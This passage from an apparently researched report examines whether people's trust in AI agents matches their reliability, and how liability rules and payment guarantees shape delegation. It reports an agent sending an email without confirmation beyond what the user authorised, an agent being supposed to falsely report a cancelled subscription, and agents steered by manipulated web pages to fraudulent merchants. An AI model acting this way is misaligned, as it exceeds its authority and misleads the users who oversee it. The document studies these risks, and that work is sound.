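Both groups of researchers also found that people were more open to an algorithm when it replaced somebody else's judgement than when it replaced their own. A person may therefore let an AI agent replace her travel agent sooner than she lets it overrule her own choice of hotel. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another explanation, that people favour algorithms when deciding for others and avoid them when deciding for themselves. That can't be the full explanation, because everyone in the 2015 studies was deciding about their own bonus, and their choices still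 depended on what they had seen.

People also differ a great deal. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings. Many came to prefer the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

Giving people some control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. This suggests that after a mistake, people could keep using an agent that prepares drafts for them to edit, even if the same mistake would make them abandon one that acts alone.

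### How quickly beliefs change

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* measured how reliable people thought an AI was after each of its successes and failures. The participants, 240 US adults, worked through three tasks in random order with what appeared to be one AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar checks, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

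People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied given how firmly they had held their initial beliefs. Suppose someone expects an AI to be 70% accurate and gives that guess as much weight as ten observations. After the AI gets three out of ten right, she should lower her estimate to 50%. If she moves half as far, she will expect 60%, twice the true rate of 30%.

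Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three or four points higher, although the AI's accuracy at checking grammar did not predict its accuracy at planning travel. By contrast, in the factory simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in other, independent controllers, possibly because the controllers were visibly separate. An agent that orders groceries and disputes bills has the same name and chat window for both, so success with groceries could easily make people too confident about disputes.

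People's confidence in themselves also affected delegation, though less strongly than their belief in the AI. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, ten more points of belief in the AI would raise that chance to about 55%, and ten more points of self-confidence would lower it to about 46%. Some of the belief in the AI came from temperament, since people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation expected the AI to be about eight percentage points more accurate before they saw any answers.

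People's beliefs about a model can change slowly even if they abandon it after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants an all-or-nothing choice between a model and a human, and most of those who were equally confident in both chose the human. A small loss of confidence in the model could therefore change many people's choices.

The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is with a real agent, because the AI's accuracy on each task stayed fixed and people found out immediately whether it was right.

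### When users miss failures

Suppose an agent fails at 5% of tasks, and its user, who looks over the results casually, notices 40% of the failures. In 100 tasks it fails five times and she notices two. She started with a flat prior, meaning that she considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she counts the other 98 tasks as successes, Bayes' rule gives an estimated failure rate of

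(2 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 2.9%

An error costs her $50, and a careful check that would prevent it costs $2 of her time. Checking pays if the failure rate is above 2/50, or 4%. At 2.9%, she expects to lose only $1.47 on an unchecked task, so she stops checking. But the true expected loss is $2.50, so skipping the check costs her an average of 50 cents per task.

More experience would not correct her estimate, which would be 2.1% after 1,000 tasks and 20 noticed failures. She may also pay less attention as her trust grows. Lee and See point out that people monitor highly trusted machines less, so trust can keep rising despite occasional faults. If she notices only one of the five failures in her second 100 tasks, her estimate falls to 2.0%.

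Her mistaken belief doesn't always lead to a bad decision. With a $2 check, if an error costs $200, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1%, and she will rightly check. If an error costs $20, the threshold rises to 10%, and she will rightly skip the check. She makes the wrong choice only when an error costs between $40 and $68. However, checks on consequential tasks tend to cost more. A $20 check on a task where an error costs $500 has the same 4% threshold as the original example, so she would again make the wrong choice.

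Slow updating could partly protect her. If she moved only half as far from her initial estimate of a 50% failure rate as Bayes' rule implies, she would still think the agent failed 26% of the time and would check everything. But the experiment covered only ten rounds per task, and people may not stay that cautious over 100 rounds.

If she knew that she noticed only 40% of failures, she could correct her estimate from 2% to 5% by dividing it by 0.4. To find that out, she would need to check some tasks carefully. Twenty checks would cost $40 and have a 36% chance of finding no failures. The company behind the agent could run these checks far more easily and publish the result.

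### What software updates do to learned trust

An update can make much of a user's experience out of date. In the studies Lee and See review, when a machine's reliability changed, people's trust followed gradually, with the largest change at first and smaller ones later. Suppose an update raises an agent's success rate in bill disputes from 60% to 90%. If its user starts out expecting 60%, and each dispute moves her estimate a tenth of the way to the new rate, she will expect about 72% after five disputes. At one dispute a month, that takes five months, and the company may have changed the model again by then.

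People who have given up on an agent may not notice when it improves, because they can't watch it carry out a task unless they let it do so. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover when a machine becomes more reliable. They also report that a machine that is unreliable at first earns less trust later, even after it improves. Some people who abandoned ChatGPT Agent in 2025 may therefore be slow to try Dots, however good Dots are.

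Updates can also change which mistakes an agent makes. A small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one, because people learn to work around the constant one. A user who knows her agent always leaves the checked bag off her flight bookings can add it herself. If an update fixes that but makes the agent occasionally book the wrong date, the agent may lose her trust even if it is more reliable overall.

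If an update makes an agent worse, users who have stopped checking may be the last to notice. They could guard against this by giving less weight to experience from before the update. With a flat prior, forty successes in a row give an estimated failure rate of 2.4%, which is below the 4% threshold. If a user then counts each of those tasks as a quarter of a new one, her estimate rises to 8.3%, and she should resume checking until about 14 more tasks have gone well. Few people are likely to do this, and many won't know that the model has changed.

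### Is calibration the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026) argue that researchers apply the idea of calibrated trust too widely. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but neither she nor the tool had checked whether she needed the shorter path.

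They argue that calibration makes sense for "small-world" problems, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown, so there may be no correct answer to compare with the AI's. The AI may also change what the person wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice. The checking example is a small-world problem because the user knows that an error costs $50. The dispute over the $85 internet bill is partly a large-world problem. Whether a 24-month contract is a good deal depends on whether the household will move, which its members may not have considered.

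This is a good reason not to treat calibrated trust as proof that delegation has gone well. But the internet dispute includes questions with clear answers, such as whether the agent mentioned the $200 cancellation fee and whether it kept to the price limit. People can be too confident about those, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. A forecast of trust can cover such questions and leave out tasks where nobody can define success.

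Some evidence also suggests that calibration is hard to measure. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 UK adults 15 AI predictions of whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that people may not have been distinguishing between them. The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

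The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The overlap between the ratings is less of a problem for a forecast, which needs only the success rate people expect. In a survey, researchers can ask how many of the next 100 bill disputes an agent would settle on terms the user would accept, without mentioning trust.

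## Does trust in today's agents match their reliability?

People's trust in today's agents often does not match the agents' reliability. In one study, people trusted an agent's flawed plans almost as readily as its correct ones. In another, none of the professionals whose work contained a serious hidden error noticed it. Yet people are wary of letting an agent send an email, even when they think it writes well. Experienced users approve more of an agent's actions without looking, but it is not yet clear from the data whether the agent is reliable enough to justify this.

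### Sending an email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) paid 20 computer science undergraduates to do five tasks with OpenClaw. All had used ChatGPT but had little experience with agents. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
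| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but the students trusted the agent with it about as much as with finding a deadline. Trust dropped only for the email. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people trust an agent less when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough to lower trust.

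That is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the email differed in other ways. It had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. In the assignment check, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. A better test would have the agent submit the assignment itself.

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent sent the message without a confirmation step. One student had told it to send the email but still thought it should have paused first. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the agent does the job competently but goes further than the user would have authorised.

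People can want to preview an agent's work without trusting the agent too little. A student who expects an agent to write a good email to a professor 95% of the time may still sensibly want to read it first, because reading it takes half a minute and a sent email can't be taken back. People's trust ratings may partly reflect how bad a failure would be, so a low rating doesn't show that they expect the agent to fail.

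### Flawed plans that people trusted

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, came closer to comparing trust with reliability. They recruited 347 people online and analysed results from 248, excluding mainly those who failed attention checks. Each person did six tasks with an agent that first wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent took it, some could do both, and some could do neither.

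Before the agent started, the researchers asked each person whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 people who could not intervene and how often the agent's result was correct.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
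| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. On average, 87% of people trusted the plan and 54% of the results were correct. This 33-point gap is only a rough measure of over-trust, because people could answer only yes or no, and someone who expected a 60% chance of success would probably have said yes.

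The flaws were hard to see. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one of them. The Japan plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Even after watching it do so, 63% of this group misjudged whether the result was correct, and nearly all of those people trusted a wrong result.

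Involving people more did not make their trust more accurate, and it had mixed effects on the results. When people could correct the agent's actions, success on the Japan trip rose from 6% to 23%. But when they could edit only the plan, success with the alarms fell from 95% to 75%, because some people damaged a plan that was already correct. Across all six tasks, people who could intervene at both stages got 56% of results right, barely more than the 54% for people who could not intervene, and they found the work more demanding.

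The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those behind Muse and Dots, so its success rates are out of date. Nobody in the study risked their own money, either. The findings about people may hold for longer, since people will still struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one if both read well. People who tended to trust machines, and people with more experience of automatic assistants, were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out a task correctly.

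### What new users expected

Some people misjudge agents because they don't know what the agents can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), 31 people thought aloud while using Operator and another agent, Manus. Each did two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

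They expected both too little and too much of the agents. One person thought she had to supply source material for her slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself. Another expected Operator to make slides on its own. When it prompted him to take over the browser to log in to Google Slides, he thought it was handing the whole job back to him.

Fourteen of the 31 people ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users did not realise anything had gone wrong. Some blamed their own computer's security settings.

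People still rated the agents highly, with average scores between 70 and 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, depending on the agent and the task. Shome and colleagues think novelty may explain some of this, and they had deliberately chosen easy tasks. Several participants were reluctant to trust the agents with passwords or bookings, so someone could rate an agent's work highly and still hesitate to give it access. That caution limits the harm from over-trust, but it could fade once people have connected their accounts and nothing bad has happened.

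### Whether expertise helps

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing a subject protects people from an agent's mistakes. The participants were 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

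The trap in this task was that the data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so somebody had to invent a stand-in. Left alone, the agent would typically build one from columns such as working patterns and then "predict" it from the same columns. The model's apparent accuracy of more than 90% was therefore meaningless.

Of the 15 people who finished a model, 11 submitted one with this error, and none of the 11 noticed it. Expertise helped only a little, since four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices submitted it. Two people asked their agents to check the work, and the agents also missed the error.

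People who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with it, but their work was no better. Because the study had only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses. Still, the result suggests that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether their trust is warranted.

The people who best understood their own models had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. People who use an agent to save time will be reluctant to spend that time checking its work, particularly if the result already looks finished.

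Novices also overestimated how closely they supervised the agent. On a five-point scale of human involvement, they described themselves as about one point more involved than the researchers judged them to be, while the experts were close to accurate. Surveys of whether people check an agent's work may therefore overstate checking most among those who know least about the task. Some of the gap, however, may be because people worked differently in this unfamiliar test than they usually do.

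### Looser approval with experience

Those studies lasted a couple of hours at most. The best evidence on longer use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time of the first study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. The study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

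Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Part of the trend may come from who keeps using the product. The study, published in February 2026, covered people who had signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked Claude Code would have left long before reaching that number. The study doesn't separate users who changed their habits from users who were always more willing to let the agent run.

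Interruptions are also a poor measure of vigilance. When Anthropic had Claude classify a large sample of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A higher interruption rate can even go with worse supervision. If new users face errors in 8% of turns and interrupt in 5%, they could be catching up to 63% of the errors. If experienced users attempt harder work, with errors in 20% of turns, and interrupt in 9%, they are catching 45% at most. (The error rates are invented.)

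Later figures suggest that users approve many requests with little scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. The 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 999 of every 1,000 were harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

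Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may exaggerate the effect of fatigue, because testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

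This weakens the idea that new users are careful and experienced ones are careless. A person who turns off approval requests may be giving up a check that catches about one dangerous action in seven. If answering the requests takes an hour a week, turning them off could be reasonable even for someone who doesn't trust the agent much.

### Telling earned trust from complacency

Users have good reason to approve more of an agent's actions automatically if they relax only where it rarely fails or where failures do little harm. They are complacent if they relax everywhere, or keep relaxing after the agent gets worse. We can't tell which is happening from a count of automatic approvals.

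There is some evidence that users' trust in agents rises with the agents' reliability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved, but they may also have grown used to it. They also know far more about the agent than most customers do, so their trust may not be typical.

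The most useful data would be the catch rate, the share of an agent's errors that its user stops. With users' consent, a company could occasionally show them a harmless fake error, such as a grocery order with the wrong delivery address, and cancel the order if they approved it. It could then compare the same users' catch rates in their first week and their sixth month. A simpler study could show one fake error each to 95 new users and 95 experienced ones. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if new users caught 60% of the errors and experienced users caught 40%.

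The company would need to report the results by type of task. Suppose an agent gets 98% of grocery orders right but only 60% of bill disputes. If its user's catch rate falls from 60% to 20% for groceries but stays at 60% for disputes, she has adapted well. If her catch rate falls to 20% for both, she is relying on the agent's success with groceries to judge its work on disputes.

Model updates offer another test of whether trust matches reliability. When a new model is worse at some task, users with well-founded trust should start checking that task more within weeks. Companies already have the logs to study this, though they have a reason not to publicize that an update made their product worse.

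### Driver-assistance systems

Drivers have been supervising automation that usually works for longer than users of AI agents have. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied how drivers' attention changes as they get used to the automation.

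The corrected results of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) cover ten people who drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger study, which followed 29 Volvo drivers in three groups for four weeks each. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with partial automation on than off. Two of the groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third drove after updates that improved both the steering and the attention reminders, but was still distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers could not say whether the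 updates caused any of the differences between groups.

Reminders to pay attention can also teach people to satisfy the reminder without paying more attention. In a second study, 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla a total of about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. By the fourth week, the rate of first reminders had risen 26%, but the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings had fallen 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated, and they looked away from the road more often around each reminder. People could learn to answer an AI agent's approval requests in the same way, since tapping "approve" on a phone takes even less effort than nudging a wheel.

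Drivers also misunderstand what their systems do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that most drivers think they can make small steering adjustments without switching the system off, whether or not their car allows it. Drivers whose cars do were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. People may therefore supervise an agent better if they do some of the work themselves, although the results with edited plans show that this can also introduce mistakes.

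It is much harder to show that the lost attention causes crashes. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in insurance claims and police reports that partial automation prevents crashes, beyond the benefit of features such as automatic emergency braking. Nissans with the system crashed less, but they did so even on slow roads where drivers gain little from using it, and they often had better headlights. The records also don't show whether the system was on when a crash happened. The lack of a clear benefit could mean that inattention cancels out the system's help, or that the system has little effect either way. Transport specialists seem to think the danger is real. In a survey reported by Reuters (*Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds*, 2026), they ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems.

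If attention falls as an agent improves, the agent can become more reliable without making its user safer. The harm depends on the failures that nobody catches:

uncaught failures = failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

| Agent's failure rate | User's catch rate | Uncaught failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3.0 |
| 4% | 20% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95 |

With these invented figures, an agent that fails less than half as often leaves its user slightly worse off, because she has nearly stopped checking its work. Once it fails only 1% of the time, her inattention hardly matters. The most dangerous period is probably in the middle, when an agent's reliability has made people less attentive but it still fails often enough to need checking. Fully driverless cars may already be past that period in the places where they operate. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often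 than people do, and those cars don't need an attentive passenger.

Users need to pay attention to catch an agent's errors, but attention is often not enough, which limits the comparison with cars. A driver who looks up in time can see a stopped lorry, but a user who reads every line on an approval screen may still miss a 24-month contract that the screen doesn't show.

### The case that trust will outrun reliability

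Agents' work looks finished whether or not it is right. People in the planning study could not tell good plans from bad, and professionals missed an error that made their results worthless. As agents improve, the remaining errors will probably be harder to find, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Failures will also be rarer, so users will have less practice at spotting them and be more inclined to approve work out of habit.

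One objection is that these studies gave people little to lose. Somebody paying her own credit card bill would presumably read the plan more carefully than a participant hoping for a bonus of five pence. That should help her catch visible errors, such as a wrong amount, but it would help much less with a hidden fee or an agent's false report that it has cancelled a subscription.

### The case that trust will lag

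There is also a case that people trust agents too little. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which half of US adults said they were more worried than excited about AI in everyday life. Most also wanted more say in how AI affects them. People also hear more about an agent that gives away a stranger's address than about a thousand correct grocery orders, and those who have never used an agent have little else to judge by.

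However, general concern about AI is poor evidence that people trust agents too little. A person can worry about jobs or privacy and still have an accurate idea of how often an agent books the right flight. Concern also doesn't stop people using AI for important matters. Researchers at Stanford's SALT Lab studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 in a project described by Anthropic (2026). More than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such work when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote before using it.

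Most of this was probably advice and preparation, the two lowest levels of delegation. If people trust AI too little, they do so mainly when the agent would take the last step itself.

Anthropic gives another argument that trust lags behind what agents can do, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long a person would need and the second how long the agent runs. METR's estimate is also for a 50% chance of success, so a user who wants 95% is right to give the agent much smaller tasks. A good part of the overhang may therefore be sensible caution.

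### Which tasks and which users

Both cases seem right for some people and some tasks. The table gives a rough judgement of each, for agents as good as those available in late 2026.

| Task | People who have not used an agent | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery orders and other errands with visible results | Under-trust | Close to calibrated |
| Sending messages in the user's name | Under-trust | Cautious at first, then over-trust if approval becomes a habit |
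| Bill disputes and negotiations | Unclear | Over-trust |
| Analysis or forms the user can't check | Unclear | Over-trust, strongest among those who know least about the subject |
| Moving large sums without approval | Little trust, perhaps justified | Unknown, because few people do it |

The first row is the most certain, because shoppers notice the wrong milk when they unpack it. The entries for people who have not used an agent are the least certain. Surveys have asked them what they would let an agent do, but rarely how often they expect it to succeed. What they would allow depends on how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is.

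The public can also trust agents too little on average while the people who delegate to them trust them too much. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of bill disputes, and five people expect it to succeed in 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% of them. Their average expectation is 71%, which is too low. If each person delegates only when they expect success at least 75% of the time, only the last two will delegate, and their average expectation is 87.5%. The three who don't delegate will never see the agent succeed. The most optimistic person overrates the agent and will discover this only if she notices its failures.

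## Do guarantees, approval steps and liability rules change how much people delegate?

People can sensibly delegate to an unreliable agent if someone else pays for its mistakes, so guarantees should increase delegation. Surveys suggest that people trust AI more with payments when a familiar payment company is involved, but the evidence so far covers what people say rather than what they delegate. The protection is also weaker than many people probably assume. In the United States, a wrong purchase by an agent usually counts as authorised if the user gave the agent permission to pay, so the protections for unauthorised payments don't cover it.

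### When delegating is worth the risk

Suppose delegating a task saves a person V, the agent fails with probability f, and a failure costs L. Delegating is worthwhile if

V > fL

In the internet dispute, delegating the call was worth $15 to the user, but the agent had a 10% chance of failing and costing her $200. The expected loss was $20, so she was better off making the call herself. She should delegate only if the agent fails less than 7.5% of the time.

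Now suppose the agent's provider promises to refund such losses. A claim succeeds with probability s and takes effort worth h, and a failure may also do harm U that no refund covers. The condition becomes

V > f[(1 − s)L + h + U]

If 80% of claims succeed, each claim takes an hour of her time, worth $20, and the failure does no other harm, a failure costs her $60 on average. Her expected loss then falls to $6, and delegating is worthwhile as long as the agent fails less than a quarter of the time.

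The agent is no better than before. The provider now expects to pay out $16 per dispute, so the user and the provider together are $7 worse off than if she had made the call herself.

She also has to discover the bad contract in time to claim. If she does so only 40% of the time, her expected loss is $14.40, and the guarantee barely makes delegation worthwhile.

A guarantee can increase reliance without changing trust. A user with a guarantee may know that the agent fails one time in ten, so her decision to delegate would not be evidence that she trusts it too much.

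### Limits on losses from cards and bank transfers

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what customers can lose to unauthorised transfers, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). A customer who reports a transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a customer who misses that deadline but reports the transfer within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A separate law limits losses from unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the card networks have voluntarily reduced cardholders' liability to zero.

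These rules protect people against thieves but not against their own bad purchases. Credit card customers also have the right to dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

The association credits the 1978 law with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. This is plausible, but the association gives no data. It also represents banks and suggests that private network rules may make new legislation unnecessary.

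The history of online banking doesn't show whether liability limits increased its use. The limits were already more than 20 years old in 2000, when about 7% of American adults banked online, so they cannot explain why use grew when it did. They also applied nationwide, so there is no unprotected group to compare. They may still have been necessary, since people might have abandoned online banking if they couldn't get a refund when thieves emptied their accounts.

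### Does an agent's mistake count as unauthorised?

US law usually treats a payment made by a customer's AI agent as authorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the law presumes a bank transfer is authorised if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent did something she did not intend. A credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions.

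Other readings are possible. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear whether these rules apply to software as they do to people. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, notes that banks can be liable for "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones, so they might have to pay for some mistakes that agents make. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks customers cannot dispute such mistakes under the current rule, and wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to update it.

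New federal rules do not seem close. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants with payment disputes, found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the bureau as of November 2026. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies against using them to avoid blame.

California is examining whether major banks unfairly make customers who let agents into their accounts bear the losses, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Banks also have a practical difficulty, because they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had allowed, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

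British law is also unsettled. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says the central problem is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority, which depends on how the rules on consent, the card issuer's terms and liability for unauthorised payments interact. In March, the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether regulation needed to change for agents' payments (Payment Expert, 2026). In July, the Treasury consulted on how the standards for consent, authentication and liability should adapt, according to Linklaters. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that the competition regulator has confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases through agents.

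The hardest cases arise when an agent stays within a broad permission but does something its user would never have wanted. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice, and another that follows manipulated web pages to a fraudulent merchant. In the second case, the criminal deceives the agent and never contacts the user, so rules written for deceived people may not apply.

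The European Union has no special rules for agents either, so its ordinary payment law applies. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) predicts that disputes will depend on whether the user consented to the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. A person who told an agent to "sort out the holiday" probably didn't specify any of the three.

### What the card companies promise

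Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, verify users' instructions, enforce the limits users set and keep records. Goodwin notes that a company that follows these rules can still face claims from its users. The rules should make disputes easier to settle, but they do not guarantee a refund when an agent buys the wrong thing.

American Express went further in April by announcing protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents, Fortune (2026) reported. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this as a future benefit for its US credit cards. The agent has to send American Express details of the purchase the cardholder approved, and the cardholder has to try to return the item before claiming. The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the error. The table applies these terms to four invented cases.

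| Instruction | What the agent does | Would the terms cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy these shoes in size 9 | Buys size 8 | Probably, after an attempted return |
| Book a direct flight under $400 | Books one with a stop | Probably |
| Buy the best laptop for a student | Buys a slow one | Probably not, because "best" is subjective |
| Move $500 to my savings account | Sends it to someone else | No, because it is not a credit card purchase |

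The third case is the most awkward because people often use an agent so that it will judge what is best. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

ChatGPT Wallet keeps the user's existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. It does not seem to add a refund for an agent's bad choice.

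Agents could also move payments away from cards. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose cheaper payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the protections cards offer. A user might save $3 on a $300 purchase but lose the right to dispute it.

### Do people trust agents more with protection?

In a Harris Poll for Visa in May 2026, 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, and 61% did when Visa secured the transaction. The results appear in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026), an article by Visa's chief product and strategy officer. Just over 1,000 of the 2,065 respondents answered the payment question for each brand tested, so the 38-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

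Visa sells payment security, so it has an interest in this result. The larger problem is that one person may take "secured" to mean protection against hackers, and another a refund if the agent buys the wrong sofa. The article doesn't compare Visa with an unnamed payment company or the person's own bank, so much of the increase could come from Visa's familiar name. The published figures also leave out the size of the payment and whether the person would approve it. They are good evidence that people's trust depends on who else is involved, but they don't show that 61% would let an agent pay.

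Deloitte asked almost 2,600 US bank customers about agents without mentioning anyone who would protect them. Of those surveyed, 83% said they would feel anxious about an agent acting on their finances without their approval, and 66% thought the risk of errors would outweigh the benefits. People who feel anxious may still delegate, and the 83% figure is weak evidence about purchases that people approve themselves.

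Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in April in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase by itself, even if they could set limits and rules first. They weren't confident that anyone would protect them, but they expected the AI company to be held responsible for mistakes.

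People may prefer agents from companies that already handle refunds. In PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy*, just over a quarter of US shoppers open to generative AI would most trust an autonomous agent from their digital wallet provider. Nearly a fifth chose a card issuer and 16% a merchant. PYMNTS attributes this to people's ability to supervise and reverse purchases. Shoppers may also suspect that a merchant's agent would try to sell them more.

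A better test would offer a refund guarantee to a randomly chosen half of an agent's new users and compare what the two groups delegate over the next three months. If the guarantee mattered, the difference should be largest for expensive purchases.

### Approval screens, spending limits and revocation

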